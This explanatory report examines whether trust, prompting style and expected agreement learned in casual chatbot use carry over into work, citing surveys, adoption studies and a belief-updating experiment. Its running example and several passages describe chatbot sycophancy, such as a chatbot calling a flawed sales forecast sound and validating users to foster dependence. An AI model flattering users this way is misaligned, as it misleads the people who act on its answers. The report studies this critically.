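# How habits formed in casual chatbot use carry over to professional reliance on AI

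## What does it mean for a chatbot habit to carry over to work?

Many people learn to use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in private life and later use the same or similar products in their jobs. Personal conversations made up more than half of the ChatGPT use that *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) measured in India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. Carry-over occurs when a person's experience with AI in one setting or task affects how they use AI in another. This report covers carry-over from casual to professional use. Casual use serves private purposes such as advice, curiosity, planning and entertainment. Professional use means paid work, here mainly analysis that other people will act on.

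Suppose an analyst at a kitchenware wholesaler has spent a year using a chatbot to plan holidays and settle arguments with friends. The analyst now pastes next quarter's sales forecast into the same chatbot and types "Does this look right?" The forecast mistakenly assumes that a hotel chain's one-off order of 4,000 pans for new kitchens last spring will repeat every year. The chatbot replies that the forecast is well structured and its assumptions are reasonable. The analyst sends the forecast to the purchasing manager, who orders the stock.

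### Terms

Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, cite a common definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an AI's output, as the analyst does by forwarding the forecast.

People can rely on AI without trusting it much. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much in response to either. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) criticised AI for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and shallow reasoning but still relied on it heavily, partly because they found it socially easier to approach than an expert. Asking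 people how much they trust AI in a survey is therefore a poor substitute for observing what they do with its answers.

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's accuracy on the task at hand. The analyst's trust may be well calibrated for train connections but not for forecasts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. For professional work, it is more useful to define overreliance narrowly, as accepting an AI error that the person could have caught. The analyst could have caught this error because the order list shows that the spring peak came from one customer. If the order list had also been wrong, accepting the forecast would not have been overreliance in this sense.

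Now suppose the analyst had the order list open, noticed the hotel chain, and forwarded the forecast anyway because the chatbot had approved it. That would be automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, even against contrary evidence. The EU's AI Act uses the same term and requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that helps human overseers stay aware of this tendency (European Commission, *Article 14*). *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (Gulati and Oliver, 2026) argues that people trust chatbots faster than they trust industrial automation, because they take fluent, quick and confident replies as signs of competence. Factory operators, by contrast, learn a machine's limits through training and repeated checks of its performance.

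The chatbot's praise for the forecast may also be sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. The analyst's question hinted at the answer they hoped for.

Psychologists use the word "habit" more strictly than people do in everyday speech. In *What is habit and how can it be used*, Gardner (2024) defines habitual behaviour as behaviour that a cue prompts automatically, because the person has learned the link by repetition in a consistent context. *Pro-environmental habits* warns that researchers often use the word merely for frequent past behaviour. An analyst who consults a chatbot daily has a habit in the stricter sense if she opens it whenever a question comes up, before thinking about the question, but not if she first weighs the alternatives each time. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found both habitual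 and "acontextual" use in young adults' accounts of their dependence on chatbots. Acontextual use may not fit this distinction well, because Gardner's definition ties each habit to a context.

### What might follow people to work

Trust, prompting style and expected agreement could each carry over, and each would look different at the analyst's desk.

If trust carries over, the analyst expects the chatbot to review forecasts about as well as it plans holidays. If a researcher asked how many of ten forecast reviews the chatbot would get right, the analyst would base the estimate largely on how well it had planned holidays. The analyst would also check fewer figures than an equally skilled colleague who had never used the chatbot outside work.

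Prompting style is how a person usually instructs a chatbot, including how much context they give, whether they follow up and whether they ask for reasons. "Does this look right?" is a fair question about a packing list, where a silly answer is easy to spot, but for a forecast it leaves out where the figures came from, which orders were unusual and what purchase depends on the result. If this habit carried over, chat logs would show messages of the same length and structure in both settings, even though the work task calls for more.

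The habit of expecting agreement is harder to see. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which chatbots gave more sycophantic personal advice than people recruited online did, so someone who often asks a chatbot about their quarrels has probably received a lot of agreement. The sycophancy comes from the system, but the person can bring the expectation of agreement to work. They might state a conclusion first and ask for confirmation, treat "looks solid" as an independent check, or rephrase the question when the reply is critical.

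Trust in a chatbot and prompting style are separate habits. Someone can write careful prompts and still believe every answer, so evidence that trust carries over to work doesn't show that prompting style does too.

Casual use also varies widely. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) cautions that simply dividing use into work and non-work hides how much the two overlap, since people write in both and may want technical help for a job or a hobby. An analyst who builds a household budget with a chatbot is practising something close to their job, including how to catch the chatbot's arithmetic errors. Habits from that kind of casual use could well help at work.

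### Other reasons for behaving alike at home and at work

If a survey found that people who accept chatbot answers unchecked at home tend to do the same at work, carry-over would be one of several possible explanations.

Some people trust machines more readily than others. Everett and colleagues call this readiness the propensity to trust automation, and report that in England it correlates at about 0.45 with the propensity to trust other people, which suggests that its origins predate chatbots. In an experiment by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 2026), people with a higher propensity to trust automation gave higher estimates of an AI's accuracy before they had seen it do anything.

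A small invented example shows how far this can go. Take 200 analysts, half of them trusting by temperament and half sceptical. A trusting analyst accepts a chatbot's answer unchecked 80% of the time, at home and at work alike. A sceptical one does so 20% of the time in both places. Within each temperament, what a person does at home has no bearing on what the same person does at work. If a researcher observes each analyst once in each setting, the expected counts are these:

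| Behaviour | Trusting analysts | Sceptical analysts | All analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts at home, accepts at work | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Accepts at home, checks at work | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Checks at home, accepts at work | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Checks at home, checks at work | 4 | 64 | 68 |

Of the 100 analysts who accept a chatbot's answers without checking them at home, 68 also do so at work, compared with 32 of the 100 who check at home. The correlation is 0.36, but none of it comes from carry-over. If every analyst stopped using chatbots privately, the acceptance rates at work would still be 80% for trusting analysts and 20% for the rest. The link disappears when we compare people of the same temperament. Among trusting analysts, 64 of the 80 who accept at home also accept at work, as do 16 of the 20 who check at home, which is 80% in both groups. Researchers measure temperament with questionnaires,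 which capture it imperfectly, so some of the correlation would remain after they adjusted for it, even without any carry-over.

Temperament alone probably doesn't explain how much a person trusts AI, because the same person trusts different systems to different degrees. Everett and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people who were more willing to trust AI in healthcare than to trust generative AI.

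The analyst may also be drawing a sensible conclusion about one system. A year of private use can reasonably shape the analyst's prior belief about how often the AI's forecasts are right, because the same model produces both kinds of answer, and a model that garbles timetables may garble totals too. Biswas and colleagues expect a rational user to reset beliefs at each new task, since accuracy varies so much between tasks. That seems too strong, because a full reset makes sense only if performance on one task gives no information about performance on the other.

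Inferring from chatbot use at home how far to trust an AI tool at work counts as carry-over, since experience at home changes behaviour at work, but it need not involve a habit or a mistake. New information should distinguish this inference from a habit, which would be slower to change. An analyst who was reasoning would become more careful after the chatbot missed two errors, or after learning that the office tool runs a different model.

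Another possibility is that people who enjoy handing tasks to software may use chatbots more at home and also choose jobs in which they can do the same. The available evidence covers who takes up chatbots, not what jobs they choose. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a study of internet browsing records, found that ChatGPT users already did slightly more productive tasks online than non-users before ChatGPT came out.

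Habits can also carry over from work to personal life. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes people who begin by drafting an email or brainstorming with a chatbot and gradually start discussing personal matters with it. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* said their wish for efficiency had spread from work tasks to exercise plans and skincare. A survey taken at a single point in time cannot show in which setting a habit began.

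### The experiment that would settle it

Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that testing analysts before and after a month of private chatbot use is not enough, because people change over a month anyway, through practice and other experience. The right comparison is with the same people under a different history. Let Y(A) be the number of errors an analyst would let through at work after private use of style A, and Y(B) the number after style B. The effect is the average of Y(A) minus the average of Y(B), at a stated time after the private use ends. No analyst can have both histories, but randomly assigning analysts to A or B makes the two groups alike on average, so the difference between the groups' average errors estimates the effect.

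The experiment would recruit several hundred working analysts and randomise their private chatbot use for some weeks. One group would talk to a chatbot that readily agrees. Another would use the same model instructed to raise objections and give reasons, and a third would use no chatbot for private matters. Further groups could use chatbots that are visibly wrong more or less often, or be coached to write fuller prompts, to separate the effects on trust, prompting and expected agreement.

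All participants would then do the same professional tasks with AI help, for example reviewing twenty forecasts. Half the forecasts would contain a planted error that the AI's review misses but analysts working alone usually find. The other half would be correct, because otherwise someone who rejects everything would look like a careful checker. The researchers would count how many errors participants accept and how many correct answers they reject, ask them to estimate the AI's accuracy, save their prompts, and note what they do when the AI disagrees with them.

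Random assignment would control for temperament, job choice and earlier influence from work by spreading them evenly across the groups. Separating habit from inference would also require running the tasks in both the familiar app and an unfamiliar one. Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005), in *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits*, followed students who transferred to a new university. Their habits of exercising, reading the newspaper and watching television survived the move only where aspects of the context stayed the same. A prompting habit should likewise weaken in an unfamiliar app, but a belief about the model should persist if people know the model is the same. The experiment would therefore have to vary the app and the model separately. The familiar app matters in practice because informal adoption, in which employees use AI at work on their own initiative and often through personal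 accounts, keeps the cues from home in place.

Even this design would probably understate the effect of years of voluntary use, because the experiment would assign people their habits. *Time to Form a Habit*, a meta-analysis of health habits, reports that habits people choose for themselves grow stronger than assigned ones.

No published study appears to have run this experiment as of early December 2026. The closest is a study by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in which 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that knew their answers to an intake survey, or one that knew nothing about them. Participants then listed uses for a paperclip. The researchers promised them ten cents for each physically possible use and a $2 bonus for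 a list without mistakes. An assistant window offered twenty suggestions, ten of them impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread or extending a wifi signal.

The groups did not differ detectably in how many impossible suggestions they accepted. The estimated differences were below 0.2 of a suggestion, and the margins of error make a gap much above half a suggestion unlikely. This is decent evidence that personalisation did not increase overreliance on this task. Whether the five days of chatting did is unknown, because every group chatted. Over the sessions, people in all three groups rated the chatbot as more competent and said they were more ready to act on its advice, but without a chat-free group, we can't tell how that affected the paperclip lists. A paperclip list is also not much like a forecast that a purchasing manager will act on.

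Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran a longer trial with OpenAI. They assigned 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2% after personal conversations and from 24.9% to 34.4% after open-ended ones. It barely changed after non-personal conversations, going from 20.2% to 19.0%. A month of assigned use can therefore change whom people say they would turn to, but the change may be limited to topics similar to those they discussed. This is some evidence against the idea that trust spreads from one use to every other. The trial included no work task and no planted errors, so it did not measure reliance.

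The evidence for or against carry-over therefore has to come from partial tests. Experiments such as that of Biswas and colleagues move people between tasks in a single sitting and can track their beliefs closely, but they don't include weeks of private use. Studies of employees capture real professional use, but the employees' history of private use was not randomly assigned. The sycophancy experiments that Akbulut and colleagues cite expose people to agreeable advice and then measure how they feel about their relationships, not how they review a forecast. Applying any of these results to the analyst requires an extra assumption, for instance that what happens between two tasks in one hour also happens between private use at the weekend and work on Monday.

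## How do private chatbot habits reach the workplace?

A private chatbot habit can affect someone's work only if they also use a chatbot at work. It is most likely to carry over if they use the same app in both places.

### How much home and work use overlap

Most messages on personal ChatGPT accounts have nothing to do with work. For a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, OpenAI's Economic Research team and the Harvard economist David Deming analysed 1.5 million conversations on consumer plans. They classed 73% of messages in June 2025 as unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Invezz's *ChatGPT is now used more for personal tasks than work, study finds* (2025).

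OpenAI has since released a longer series, for which a language model sorts a million messages a month from adult users. In *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, Rijo (2026) reports that its non-work share rose from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026. OpenAI enlarged its sample and restated the earlier months, so the gap between 73% and 67.8% does not mean that people have gone back to using ChatGPT for work. In September 2026, about three-quarters of messages on the Free plan were not about work, compared with 57.6% on Go, a cheap paid plan. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out company accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI warns that the data therefore probably understate business use.

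These figures are shares of messages, so they don't show how many people use chatbots both privately and for work. A work share of 30% would arise if ten people each sent 30 of their 100 monthly messages about work, and all ten could then carry habits from private use into work. The share would also be 30% if three of them sent only work messages and the other seven sent none, but then nobody could carry habits over.

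Surveys of people come closer. For Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos questioned 2,021 US adults in March 2026. Among employed people who had used AI in the past week, half used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. The share depended heavily on who paid:

| Type of access | Employed users who use AI at least as much for work as privately |
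|---|---|
| Free tier | 38% |
| Subscription the user pays for | 58% |
| Subscription the employer provides | 76% |

Epoch AI leaves open whether a company subscription leads people to use AI at work or whether people who already use it heavily there ask for a subscription. People who pay for their own subscription are the most interesting group for studying how habits carry over, since many of them probably use one account for both work and private errands.

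Other surveys also show that private use is more common than use at work. The University of Iowa (2026) surveyed 1,000 people and found that, of those familiar with generative AI, more than half used it for personal activities and 35% used it at work. Among full-time employees, personal use was also more common than work use. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 38% of employed US adults used chatbots for tasks at work in February.

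*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that the people who use generative AI at work are largely the same people who use it privately. It analysed survey answers from 11,609 US workers. Those who used generative AI at work were 37 percentage points more likely to use it outside work than workers of similar age, education and broad occupation who didn't use it at work.

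People also ask chatbots for similar things at work and at home. Practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring and health questions, is the largest topic on personal ChatGPT accounts, at 28.1% of all messages, as Rijo reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026). Among work requests from the United States, help with decisions is the most common, at 21.6%, and requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year, according to Rijo's *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026).

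The exact percentages for work tasks are somewhat uncertain because a classifier labels chats from their text, usually without information about the user's occupation. Bick and colleagues found that this tends to produce generic labels. The classifier filed more than 15% of ChatGPT messages under editing written material, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. Still, someone who asks a chatbot which washing machine to buy on Sunday and which supplier to choose on Monday is making much the same kind of request, probably in similar words.

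### Two routes into work

Employees may start using AI at work on their own (informal adoption), or their employer may introduce it, sometimes with training and rules (employer-led adoption). *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) measured both in a survey of nearly 10,000 German employees in the second half of 2024. It found that 64% used AI at work at least occasionally and about 20% used it often or always. Only about a third of the users said their employer had introduced their main AI tool.

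Informal users were about twice as numerous as those whose employer had introduced the tool, but they used AI less: 23% used it often or always, compared with 45% of the employer-introduced group. Regular users were therefore split almost evenly between the two groups, with about 46 informal users and 45 employer-introduced users in every 300 users overall. Habits from home would have the widest reach among people who use AI at work only now and then.

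The survey doesn't show how many informal users brought their tool from home. Arntz and colleagues asked whether the employer had introduced the tool, but not whether the person had used it privately first or whose account it ran on. They also counted translation software, voice assistants and collaborative robots as AI, although text tools such as ChatGPT and DeepL were by far the most common in both informal and employer-introduced use. They didn't measure why informal use is so widespread, but they plausibly suggest that it is partly because many of these tools are free and suit both personal and professional purposes.

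Similar people increased their AI use by either route, mainly those with more education and more complex jobs. Personality played a small part. Employees who scored higher on openness or extraversion were about 2.5 percentage points more likely to have increased their use since 2019, while those with a degree or a master craftsperson's qualification were 10 to 15 points more likely. The small differences by personality weaken the rival explanation that a general personality trait drives similar behaviour at home and at work, but they don't rule it out, because the survey did not measure trust in machines.

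Employees whose employer had introduced their AI tool were about 8 percentage points more likely than informal users to have had job-related training in the past year. The difference disappeared when Arntz and colleagues compared employees in the same workplace, so it seems that employers who introduce AI tools also train their staff more in general. Informal users may still get less help in replacing habits from home with better ones, but the survey can't show this because it covered all job-related training, not AI training specifically.

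American figures also point to an informal route. In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 49% said their organisation had integrated it, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At least 4% of employees therefore used AI at work without believing that their employer had adopted it. The real share is larger, because many people whose employers have adopted AI do not use it. Gallup explained a similar gap in an earlier survey, in comments quoted by HR Dive, by saying that some employees use personal AI tools or use AI without knowing their employer's strategy.

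Harmonic Security, which sells software for monitoring employees' AI use, has published data on staff who mix personal and company accounts. The data can illustrate account mixing but can't establish how common it is, because the company profits if the problem looks large and its customers are not a random sample of employers.

### What employers change

Employers' actions appear to make a large difference to who uses AI at work, which suggests that private habits do not largely decide it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed Danish workers in occupations that chatbots can help with. Take-up was 83% among workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use and 47% among those whose employers did not.

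Employers did not choose at random which workers to encourage, so some of the 36-point gap may exist because firms encourage chatbots where they are most useful. Even without encouragement, nearly half of workers used chatbots, and many of them may have brought the habit from private life.

Managers seem to matter in the United States too. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports on a February 2026 Gallup study of 23,717 employees. In organisations that provide AI tools, 78% of employees who strongly agreed that their manager supports AI use were frequent users, compared with 44% of the rest. The employees rated their own managers, so enthusiasts may have noticed support that sceptical colleagues overlooked.

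Microsoft and 66 large firms ran an experiment that removes unequal access, one obvious cause of uneven use. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes how the firms recruited 7,137 workers and gave a random half of them Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, documents and video meetings. The firms were supposed to keep to this assignment for six months, but some workers in the other half got licences anyway. Workers with a licence were free to use Copilot or ignore it.

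Licensed workers used the tool in 41% of weeks on average. About one in ten never opened it, and 1.6% used it every week. Averages for whole firms ran from 6.3% of weeks to 75%. Chance cannot explain a range that wide. Firms had an average of about 54 licensed workers, and the standard deviation between individuals was 30 points, so random differences in who took part would typically shift a firm's average by about 4 points (30 divided by the square root of 54).

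The range in use is also hard to explain by private habits. Every large firm employs some people who chat with AI at home and some who don't, so habits from home should produce larger differences between colleagues than between firms. Yet a person's firm alone accounted for 25.6% of the variation in use, while their earlier email, meeting and document activity accounted for 11.8%. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training and management explain much of the difference between firms, but they had no data on either.

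This evidence counts against private habit as the main reason people take up AI at work, but private habit may still matter. People's firms and earlier work patterns together explained only about 30% of the variation. The researchers had no record of private chatbot use, so habits from home could account for part of the rest. The experiment also began in September 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old and few people can have had long-standing habits with it.

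Both the Danish survey and the Copilot experiment measure whether people use AI, not how they use it. An employer's encouragement may get a reluctant analyst to open the chatbot without affecting what the analyst types or how carefully they read the reply. A person with years of private practice could respond to the same encouragement by using the chatbot at work exactly as they do at home.

### From work to home

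Experience with AI seems to spread from one part of life to another, but the best available estimate is of the effect of work use on private use. Bick and colleagues wanted to know whether using AI at work leads people to use it privately, or whether keen people simply use it everywhere. To separate the two, they calculated how often *other* workers use AI for each task in a person's job, then averaged these rates into an index. Someone who analyses data and writes reports scores high, and someone who mainly serves customers in person scores low, whatever either of them thinks of technology.

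Within broad occupational groups, a worker whose index was 10 points higher was about 9 percentage points more likely to use AI at work and about 4.5 percentage points more likely to use it at home. If the index affects home use only through AI use at work, dividing the second figure by the first implies that starting to use AI at work raises the chance of private use by about 50 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 25 to 76 points.

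The result depends on workers with different tasks being otherwise equally inclined to use AI, and they may not be. Within finance, for example, people who like new software may move towards analytical jobs. Work tasks may also affect what people do at home, since someone who writes reports for a living may write more letters and applications in the evening. Comparing people within narrower occupations would help, but in a similar analysis of how AI use spreads between work tasks, Bick and colleagues found that tasks vary too little within narrow occupations for the method to work well.

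The researchers attribute the pattern to learning. Once people know what AI is good for and how to instruct it, using it for something else takes less effort. If so, the same should happen in the other direction, and a year of planning holidays with a chatbot would make it easier to start using one at work. The study doesn't test that direction, and it records only whether people use AI, not whether they carry over their trust or their way of prompting.

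Bick and colleagues also found that people differ a great deal in how readily they use AI, even for identical tasks. The task explains about 11% of the variation in whether workers use AI for it, and adding differences between workers raises this to 44%. Each worker in the survey has one main job, so these differences include the employer as well as the person's skills, beliefs and earlier experience. The result is therefore compatible with the Copilot experiment, in which the firm mattered so much, but neither finding isolates the effect of private habit.

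If the kitchenware analyst first used chatbots at the office, the careless "Does this look right?" could be a work habit that later spread to holiday planning, rather than a private habit carried into work, as one might first assume.

### Habit in research on technology adoption

Researchers who study why people adopt technology began to consider habit fairly late. A standard model of the early 2000s, the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT), predicted whether employees would use a new system from how useful and easy to use they expected it to be, what people around them thought, and how much support they had. Venkatesh, Thong and Xu (2012) adapted the model to consumers under the name UTAUT2 and added enjoyment, value for money and habit. They tested it on 1,512 users of mobile internet and measured their actual use four months after a first survey. The extended model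 explained 52% of the variation in use, compared with 40% for the original.

In UTAUT2, habit strengthens people's intention to keep using a technology and also leads them to use it regardless of what they intend. The model takes its definition of habit from Limayem, Hirt and Cheung (2007), who define it as the extent to which people tend to use a system automatically because of learning. In their study of web use, intentions predicted behaviour less well when habit was stronger. Habit was stronger in people who had used the web often, were satisfied with it and used it for many different things.

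Private chatbot users often meet all three conditions. The finding about intentions also suggests why a company rule may not be enough. An analyst may intend to keep client figures out of a personal account and still paste them in on a busy afternoon, because the analyst always opens that app when stuck.

These models only partly explain how private habits reach the workplace. Researchers usually measure habit by asking people whether, for example, using the technology has become natural to them, which does not reveal what triggers the behaviour. UTAUT2 predicts consumers' continued use of a single technology, but not what happens when they take it to work.

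Polites and Karahanna (2012) studied how people respond to a new system when they already use an old one out of habit. The habit produced inertia, a tendency to stay with the current system even if a better one is available. Inertia made the new system seem harder to use and less of an improvement, and it lowered people's intention to use it by more than those impressions would explain.

This finding leads to opposite predictions depending on which habit is older. For an employee who has built spreadsheets by hand for fifteen years, the old system is the spreadsheet, and habit discourages the use of any AI. Kemp's figures are consistent with this. In organisations that provide AI tools, 46% of employees who don't use them and 36% of those who rarely do said they preferred to keep working as they do now. Some may have weighed the alternatives carefully, so habit may not fully explain their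 preference.

An employee who has used ChatGPT at home for two years is accustomed to it, and habit discourages them from switching to the assistant their employer has chosen. They may keep a personal account open next to the company's tool. If so, informal use would continue after employers introduce their own assistants, and private habits would keep reaching work through personal accounts.

### What the same app carries along

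Adoption research treats habit as a matter of degree, while psychologists ask what triggers it. In *A New Look at Habits and the Habit-Goal Interface* (2007), Wood and Neal include places, other people and preceding actions among the possible cues. Once a cue is strongly associated with a response, it can trigger that response even if the person has no particular goal in mind.

A habit should weaken when its cues disappear, as it did for the transfer students in the study by Wood and colleagues. Starting a job, or moving from the sofa to an office, changes many cues at once, including the room, the colleagues and the time of day.

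With a chatbot, however, the cues closest to the behaviour may not change. An analyst who opens a personal account at work sees the same icon, list of past conversations and empty text box as at home. The action just before may also be the same, such as switching to another browser tab after getting stuck. Earlier office software did not usually look like something people used at home for relationship advice. This continuity is one reason account mixing matters to designers of assistants.

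A chatbot habit also has separate parts, each with its own cue. People turn to the chatbot when they are stuck or have a question. The text box probably prompts them to type a short request without background, and a fluent, well-formatted reply may prompt them to accept the answer. A company can change one of these cues and leave the others in place.

A belief about the model's accuracy, by contrast, can survive a change of app. Taking habits and beliefs together gives predictions for four situations at work:

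| Situation at work | Habits from private use | Belief about the AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Personal account, familiar kind of request, such as rewording an email | Strong carry-over, because nearly all the cues are present | Strong carry-over, and mostly justified |
| Personal account, new kind of task, such as reviewing a forecast | Strong carry-over, because the app and the text box are the same | Depends on how similar the person thinks the tasks are |
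| Company chatbot in a new app that runs the same model | Weaker at first, though a similar text box may revive the usual way of asking | Strong carry-over if the person knows that the model is the same |
| AI button inside a spreadsheet, with a different model and no text box | Weak carry-over | Weak, unless the person thinks of all AI as one thing |

The second row should worry an employer most, because the habits carry over fully but the experience behind them is little guide to the task. The analyst's forecast belongs in that row.

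These predictions concern the first weeks or months. New cues can support new habits, so a person who moves to a company chatbot will eventually form habits there too, good or bad. The switch is therefore a good time for an employer to teach people how to brief an AI and check its work, before those habits form. Copilot use in the experiment changed most in the early period. In the average week, 55% of licensed workers used it when they first got access, compared with about 37% in the last two months. Time pressure should strengthen old habits throughout, because it gives people less chance to think about what they are doing.

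The adoption data described here cannot test the claims in the table, because they record at most how often people use AI and for which tasks. To test those claims, researchers would have to compare how the same people use a chatbot in a familiar app and in an unfamiliar one.

One group of users may not fit the table, because their use seems to depend very little on the setting. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* reports on 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who agreed that they felt dependent on chatbots typically used them several times a day, and the others several times a week. One participant said that AI was the first thing that came to mind whenever there was a question to answer. The paper uses the term "acontextual use" for turning to chatbots across many settings, whether or not they are appropriate there.

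Cue theory can explain how a chatbot habit carries over to work if the cue is having a question. Someone who has learned to open a chatbot whenever they don't know something will encounter that cue at home, in a lecture and in a budget meeting. A new app or office would then do little to interrupt the habit, although it might change how the person phrases a request.

The participants who felt dependent were also more eager to use chatbots in their own jobs, with a median answer of 4 on a five-point scale, compared with 3 among the rest. Of the fifteen design features the researchers asked about, only the chatbot's validation of the user's thoughts and feelings clearly separated the groups. Those who felt dependent said this validation somewhat increased their use.

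In this study, young adults described themselves and people they know. The researchers didn't observe them at work, and recruited some of them through a newsletter for interns, who may be unusually comfortable with technology. The accounts also don't show that private use came first. One programmer now has chatbots write large parts of the code and reviews the result. The programmer linked this change to a general pressure to move faster.

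## Does trust earned on one task carry over to another?

People seem to carry some, but far from all, of their trust in an AI from one task to the next. Biswas and colleagues ran the most direct test, in which 240 American adults did three tasks with what looked like a single AI assistant. None of the tasks was professional work, so the results may not apply to the analyst's forecast.

### One assistant, three tasks

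Participants judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips and answered everyday questions about pictures. Each participant did the three tasks in a random order, with ten rounds of each, for a total of 7,200 rounds across all participants. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right in 30% of the grammar rounds, 60% of the travel rounds and 90% of the picture rounds.

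Before each task, participants estimated on a scale from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to answer correctly (their prior belief). In every round, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer for them. They saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, and their own if they had given one, then estimated the AI's chances again. The last estimate for each task was their posterior belief.

Participants' beliefs partly carried over from one task to the next. Those whose belief was 10 points higher after one task began the next with a belief about 3 points higher (a coefficient of 0.296). A simpler regression that pools all observations gives about 4 points (0.432).

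Within each task, people learned from the feedback, but slowly. The researchers compared them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. In their version, the correct change in belief after round *t* is

(*f* − *m*) / (*n* + *t*)

Here *f* is 1 if the AI was right in that round and 0 if it was wrong, and *m* is the belief that Bayes' rule gives just before the round, written as a proportion. *n* measures how firmly the person holds their prior. An *n* of 10 means they hold it as firmly as if they had already watched the AI for ten rounds.

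To estimate *n*, the researchers asked people before each task what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong one. A person who starts at 80% and expects to move to about 82% after a correct answer and 73% after a wrong one has an *n* of 10. Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as far as the formula prescribes.

### What this would mean for two analysts

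Suppose two equally skilled analysts, Mara and Jonas, start using a chatbot to review forecasts at work after a year of using it privately. Mara thinks it is right 90% of the time, and Jonas thinks 60%. If they behave like the participants, this 30-point difference would lead to a difference of about 9 points in their expectations at the start of the work task (30 × 0.296). Mara might then expect 80% of the reviews to be right, and Jonas 71%.

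Suppose also that the chatbot gets only half of its forecast reviews right. The analysts learn the outcome of ten reviews, five right and five wrong, and each gives their prior the same weight as ten reviews (*n* = 10). Under Bayes' rule, Mara's belief should fall to (8 + 5) / 20, or 65%, a drop of 15 points. If she updates at 0.52 times that rate, it falls by only about 8 points.

| Belief that the chatbot will be right | Mara | Jonas | Difference |
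|---|---|---|---|
| After a year of private use | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Before the first forecast review | 80% | 71% | 9 points |
| After ten reviews, following Bayes' rule | 65% | 60.5% | 4.5 points |
| After ten reviews, at 0.52 times the Bayesian rate | 72.2% | 65.5% | 6.7 points |

After ten reviews, Mara still overestimates the chatbot by 22 points, but only about 7 of these come from her better private experience. Jonas, who was much less impressed at home, still overestimates it by nearly 16. In this example, starting with expectations that are too high and correcting them slowly accounts for more of the error than the difference between the analysts' private histories.

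The exact figures depend on how firmly people hold their priors. Mara would end at 67% with an *n* of 2 and at 76% with an *n* of 30. The example also assumes that the rate of 0.52, which describes how people reacted to single rounds, applies to a run of ten.

People would probably correct themselves even more slowly in real work. The participants learned the right answer within seconds, but someone who forecasts quarterly sales waits months for each result and needs two and a half years to collect ten. Even someone in Mara's position who updated perfectly on the evidence would need fifty outcomes to come within five points of the truth.

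A 9-point difference in belief would change behaviour only modestly. Biswas and colleagues found that people who believed more strongly in the AI let it answer more often. In their basic model, someone who would hand over 50% of decisions would hand over about 54% if their belief were 9 points higher. That extra decision in roughly every 25 may still matter to a company if it is a large order of pans. People who felt more confident in their own ability handed over fewer decisions, so an experienced analyst might rely on the chatbot less than Mara's belief alone would suggest.

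### Carry-over or temperament?

The coefficient of 0.296 relates one belief to another, so it does not prove that experience on the earlier task caused the later belief. People who are trusting by temperament, or who tend to give high numbers on any scale, would also report a high posterior on one task and a high prior on the next.

The researchers' model gives each participant a separate baseline but treats it as unrelated to the person's earlier belief, even though the two are clearly related in a trusting person. Adding measures of AI literacy and of how much people enjoy thinking hard left the coefficient at 0.297. This check did not include people's general propensity to trust automation, although it predicted initial beliefs in the same experiment.

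An analysis in the appendix avoids the problem by comparing each participant only with themselves. The coefficient then drops to 0.041, which is indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that stable differences between people explain much of the original figure, but 0.041 is probably too low because each person moved between tasks only twice. If someone happened to start the second task with an unusually high prior, their posterior for that task would also tend to be high. Their prior for the third task would then look low by comparison, which would hide some of the carry-over.

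The random order of the tasks provides cleaner evidence. Chance decided whether a person had just seen the AI do well or badly, so temperament cannot explain the effect on their next prior. That prior was 0.088 points higher for each additional point of accuracy on the previous task. Someone who had just watched the AI get 90% right therefore started about 5 points higher than someone who had just watched it get 30% right, with a margin of error from roughly 3 to 8 points.

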